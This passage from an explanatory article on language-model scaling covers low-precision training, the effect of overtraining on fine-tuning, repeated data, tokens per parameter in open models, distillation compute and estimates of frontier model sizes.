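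Another remedy is to train with low-precision parameters from the start, so that the model adapts to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that this reduces later damage, but that it also makes the model behave as if it had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ_w))

When the whole computation runs at the same precision, the fitted scaling laws put the best choice at 7 to 8 bits. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to keep the same loss. For a fixed model size, the best training precision rises with tokens per parameter, so very low precision suits heavily overtrained models least.

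OpenAI and Moonshot already use this approach. They ran the later training stages of the gpt-oss models and Kimi K2 Thinking, all released in 2025, with most parameters at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar law to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters trained with low-bit weights. Its longest runs used 50 billion tokens, at most about 60 per parameter, so the law remains untested at the tokens-per-parameter ratios of models like Llama 3 8B.

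### Fine-tuning

Almost every model that people use is fine-tuned after pre-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that too much pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned two pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

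Their explanation is that longer training makes parameters more sensitive to any change, so the same movement during fine-tuning destroys more of what the model had learned. In smaller controlled experiments, random noise added to the parameters also did more harm after longer training. This resembles the quantization result, since rounding also slightly changes every parameter.

The learning rate could be part of the cause here too, because the two OLMo-1B versions came from the same run and the later one had trained at a lower rate. Catalan-Tatjer's team cite Singh and colleagues (2025), whose work indicates that the final learning rate affects how well a model adapts to fine-tuning. A drop of 2% is also small compared with the inference savings from a smaller model, though the last 700 billion tokens still made the model worse in this case.

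Roberts and colleagues compared small overtrained models with larger compute-optimal ones, rather than one model trained for different lengths of time. The best ratio was lower after fine-tuning than before, but still far above 20 tokens per parameter. When they fine-tuned on the questions as well as the answers, an overtrained model with 149 million parameters scored 56.1% on SciQ, while a compute-optimal model with 901 million scored 29.0%.

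The smaller model again had more attempts per question, so the result doesn't show that it would do better if each model had only one. All the models also used the same fine-tuning learning rate, which may not suit sensitive and robust models equally well. The two studies are compatible, because overtraining can make fine-tuning harder and still be the better choice overall.

### Repeated data and the stock of text

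Long runs also need a lot of text. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model would need 750 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Llama 3 8B was trained on. A developer without that much text can train on the same text several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens:

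D_eff = U · [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and the fitted constant R*, about 15.4, sets how fast repeats lose value. Up to four passes over the data gave almost the same loss as fresh text. With endless repetition, the formula caps the effective amount of data at 16.4 times the distinct text.

The table applies the formula to the 400-billion-parameter example.

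| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh passes | Distinct tokens needed to equal 750 trillion | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 750 trillion | 750 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 201 trillion | 804 trillion |
| 10 | 7.8 | 96 trillion | 959 trillion |
| 40 | 15.2 | 49 trillion | 1,976 trillion |

Making four passes over the same text cuts the amount of text needed by nearly three quarters and adds only 7% to the training compute. Making 40 passes takes more than 2.6 times as much compute as training without repetition. The experiments went up to about 900 billion tokens, so these figures are extrapolated far beyond the tested range.

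*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already allows for differences in quality and for several passes over the text, so repetition can't stretch it much further. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model of about 160 billion parameters, so scarce text limits heavy overtraining of large models long before it limits small ones. The 400-billion-parameter model would need 2.5 times the central estimate, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs only 5% of it.

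When text is scarce but compute is plentiful, a larger model may be the better use of the compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that adding parameters and passes over the text eventually led to overfitting. They prevented this with about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Larger models then kept improving on the same text, and combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimated that the full method could match the standard one with 5.17 times less data.

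A group of large models is expensive to run, which would defeat the purpose of overtraining. Kim's team therefore used distillation, training a small model to imitate the group's outputs. The small model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit from combining models. The team's main experiments used only 200 million tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 75,000 times as many, so the gain at commercial scale is a forecast. If the forecast holds, a developer short of text could get a better small model by training large models first and distilling them than by repeating the text many more times.

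## What have developers done about model size, training data and distillation?

Since 2023, most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trained them well past 20 tokens per parameter. The first table covers dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Epoch AI and Eric Tramel, whose list runs to February 2026, collected most of the figures from developers' own reports. The table's newest model comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

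| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | about 145 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
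| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,125 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 21.9 trillion | about 3,100 |

Developers often train every size in a family on the same text, so the smallest models end up with the most tokens per parameter. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for each of the three Llama 3 sizes in the table, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for every Qwen3 model. These ratios seem to depend more on how much text the developer had than on a separate forecast of demand for each model.

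A developer who already has a large training set needs relatively little compute to train a small model on all of it. Qwen3 0.6B has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Qwen3 32B, so its whole training run took about a fiftieth of the compute. By the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, though, the small model's limited size adds about 0.42 to its loss and its limited data only 0.02. The second half of its training text lowered the loss by less than 0.01.

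Unlike the other recent models, Llama 3.1 405B was trained at almost exactly the ratio that Meta's own experiments found to be compute-optimal for its budget, about 40 tokens per parameter. The direct fit by Czech and colleagues would lower that optimum to roughly 16, which would make even this model somewhat overtrained.

### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, so they have two ratios of training tokens to parameters, one based on all the parameters stored and the other on the smaller number active on each token. The figures for DeepSeek's newest models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Moonshot AI's first trillion-parameter model from *Kimi K2* (2025).

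| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | about 30 | 953 |
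| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman found in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Some of that growth comes from the switch to mixtures of experts, which lowers the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 20 times Chinchilla's ratio by active parameters but almost the same ratio by total parameters.

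Longer training also contributed. Among dense models of about 70 billion parameters, the ratio rose from 22 for LLaMA 65B in February 2023 to 248 for Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024. The largest models seem to have fallen behind the trend since then. At 3.1-fold growth a year, a ratio of 400 in August 2025 would have reached about 1,700 by November 2026, but the 2026 flagships in the table have between 640 and 953 tokens per active parameter. With so few models, this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

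Active parameters determine most of the compute for each token, and total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. Neither count alone determines quality. *K2-Horizon* compares a dense 32-billion-parameter model with a sparse one, 36B-A4B, that its team trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. The sparse model uses about a seventh as many parameters per token, but at the end of pre-training it trailed the dense model by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests.

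The sparse model, K2-Horizon 36B-A4B, was trained on about 4,700 tokens per active parameter, or 590 per total parameter. Since it performs almost like a dense model trained on 680 tokens per parameter, the ratio to total parameters gives a better idea of how overtrained it is. This may not apply to much sparser models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about a thirty-third of its parameters active, compared with an eighth in the K2-Horizon model. The sparse K2-Horizon model also had a new attention design, which may have affected the comparison.

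A model with more total parameters doesn't always take more compute to train. By the 6ND rule, with active parameters as N, the dense 32B model took about twice the pre-training compute of K2-Horizon's 375B flagship. The parameter count can also vary for a dense model, depending on what it includes. K2-Horizon 7B has 9 billion parameters if we include those that convert tokens into numbers and back, which lowers its ratio of training tokens to parameters from about 3,150 to 2,440.

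### Distillation

The number of tokens per parameter also leaves out compute spent on other models used in training. In distillation, a small model, called the student, learns to imitate another model, called the teacher. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student also learns which alternatives were plausible.

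In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied when distillation is worth doing. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, then fitted a law that predicts the student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. In this law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only by changing the teacher's loss.

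In distillation, as the teacher's loss falls, the student's loss first falls and then rises, because the student can't reproduce predictions too far beyond its ability. A small student may therefore learn more from a mediocre teacher than from the best one available.

The compute for one student has three parts. With S for the student and T for the teacher, it is about

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

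The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's training text, and the third is for training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, the third term doesn't affect the decision. If the teacher is used for several students, the developer can divide the third term among them, and can also divide the second by storing the teacher's predictions.

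Busbridge's team found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve several students, but only up to an amount of student compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a new teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. The longer a small model trains, the less it gains from a teacher, so distillation and heavy overtraining are partly substitutes.

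A student can also outperform its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) includes a case where the teacher had trained on only 10 billion tokens. On Wikipedia text, the teacher's perplexity, a measure of error derived from the loss, was 19.48, and the student's was 15.91.

Google used distillation to pre-train all the Gemma 3 models, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Tramel lists 2 trillion training tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. Unlike Meta and Alibaba, Google trained its smaller models on less text than its larger ones. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, fewer than Llama 3 8B.

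That ratio understates the compute behind the model. Suppose its teacher had 27 billion parameters, like the largest Gemma 3 model. Running the teacher over 4 trillion tokens would take 2.25 times as much compute as training the student. If the teacher had trained on 14 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 24 times as much compute as the student's. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training method similar to Gemma 3's.

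Some developers use distillation after pre-training. The K2-Horizon team refined its 0.9-billion-parameter model with several teacher models instead of the supervised fine-tuning that its larger models received. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. It did this even for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, so distilled models aren't always small.

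Training on text written by another model is a simpler form of distillation, and the ratio also leaves out the compute used to write that text. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic. Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, to rewrite web pages for Nemotron-3 Nano, which has 3.5 billion. Writing a token with the Qwen model takes about 6 billion FLOPs, and training Nemotron on it takes 21 billion. The rewriting adds nearly 30% to the training compute for each synthetic token, not counting the prompts or any text Nvidia threw away.

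### Did frontier models shrink?

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made the best-known case that these models had shrunk. He started from the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If the earlier growth had continued, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

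Speed and price suggested otherwise, since larger models are slower and cost more to run.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil modelled the cost of running smaller versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour. He estimated that a model would need to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, to match GPT-4o's speed and price at a profit. He said the parameter count could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

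Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because even GPT-4 might have broken even at Sonnet's speed and price with a very efficient setup. He assumed that Anthropic charges a large margin, which would require a smaller model, and also considered that Sonnet hardly slowed down on long texts. Open models are independent evidence of the general trend toward smaller models. Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index.

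Erdil gave four main reasons for the fall:

- Demand for AI products jumped after GPT-4's release, which made overtraining and distillation worthwhile.
- Developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which favours smaller models.
- Reasoning models write many hidden tokens before each answer, so fast and cheap output became more valuable.
- Synthetic data gave developers a way to spend more compute on training without making the model larger.

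He didn't expect models to keep shrinking. The switch to Chinchilla's law could happen only once, and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. Better hardware would also make larger models affordable. He expected the next generation in the first half of 2025 and gave an 80% chance that most of those models would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

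### Growth since 2024

Open models have grown in total size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. Its successor in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* listing is the same size. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of AI agents, includes a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters.

| Earlier model | Later model | Growth in total parameters | Change in active parameters |
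|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.4× | 37 to 49 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | 2.8× | 32 to 104 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 | 2.1× | 32 to 40 billion |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 1.7× | 22 to 17 billion |

Active parameter counts mostly grew more slowly than total counts, and Qwen's fell. Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a quarter as many on each token. The largest open models now have more total parameters than ever, but their active parameter counts are still well below the 2024 peak.

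In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first of the open models here to exceed the size reported for GPT-4. That was a year later than Erdil forecast for the next generation of models, but his forecast also covered closed models, whose sizes remain unknown.

Memory in inference hardware helps explain the timing. A model runs best when all its parameters fit in one group of closely linked chips, because sending data between groups slows each token. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. If half of that holds parameters at 4 bits each and the rest holds users' text, the server has room for about 1.1 trillion parameters. Nvidia's later GB200 racks, with 72 linked chips, have about 14 terabytes, enough for about 14 trillion parameters on the same assumptions. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes for its parameters alone, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips.

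A closed model with 10 trillion parameters would therefore have been practical to run in 2026, but this doesn't show that anyone built one. Larger hardware and sparser models have also made it harder to infer a model's size from its price. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and Erdil used the same price to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

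Bojie Li tried a different approach in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). A model can reason its way to some answers, but it has to store an obscure fact, and each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. Li wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of difficulty, with a penalty for wrong answers. He compared the scores of 89 open models with their known sizes and got

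score = 0.147 · log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving for N turns a closed model's score into an estimate of its size. For GPT-5.5, the result was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a score ten percentage points higher multiplies the estimated model size by nearly five. Two other researchers reran Li's code and found that it raised negative scores to zero at each level of difficulty, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so distorted the line that Li extended to the largest models. The researchers also removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers. They estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

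Li accepted the criticism and reported that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters for the same model. He agreed that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His original estimate for GPT-4o also differed from Erdil's, at 720 billion parameters compared with 200 billion. The method is unreliable for some models of known size too. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the original version gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 could be much smaller or much larger than the size reported for GPT-4.

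Another of Li's findings held up when the two researchers checked it. Models released in early 2026 were no better at recalling obscure facts than models of the same size from 2023, even though developers had greatly increased the amount of training text. Similarly, DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which it attributes to V4-Flash's smaller size, but reaches comparable results on reasoning tasks when it can use more tokens for thinking.
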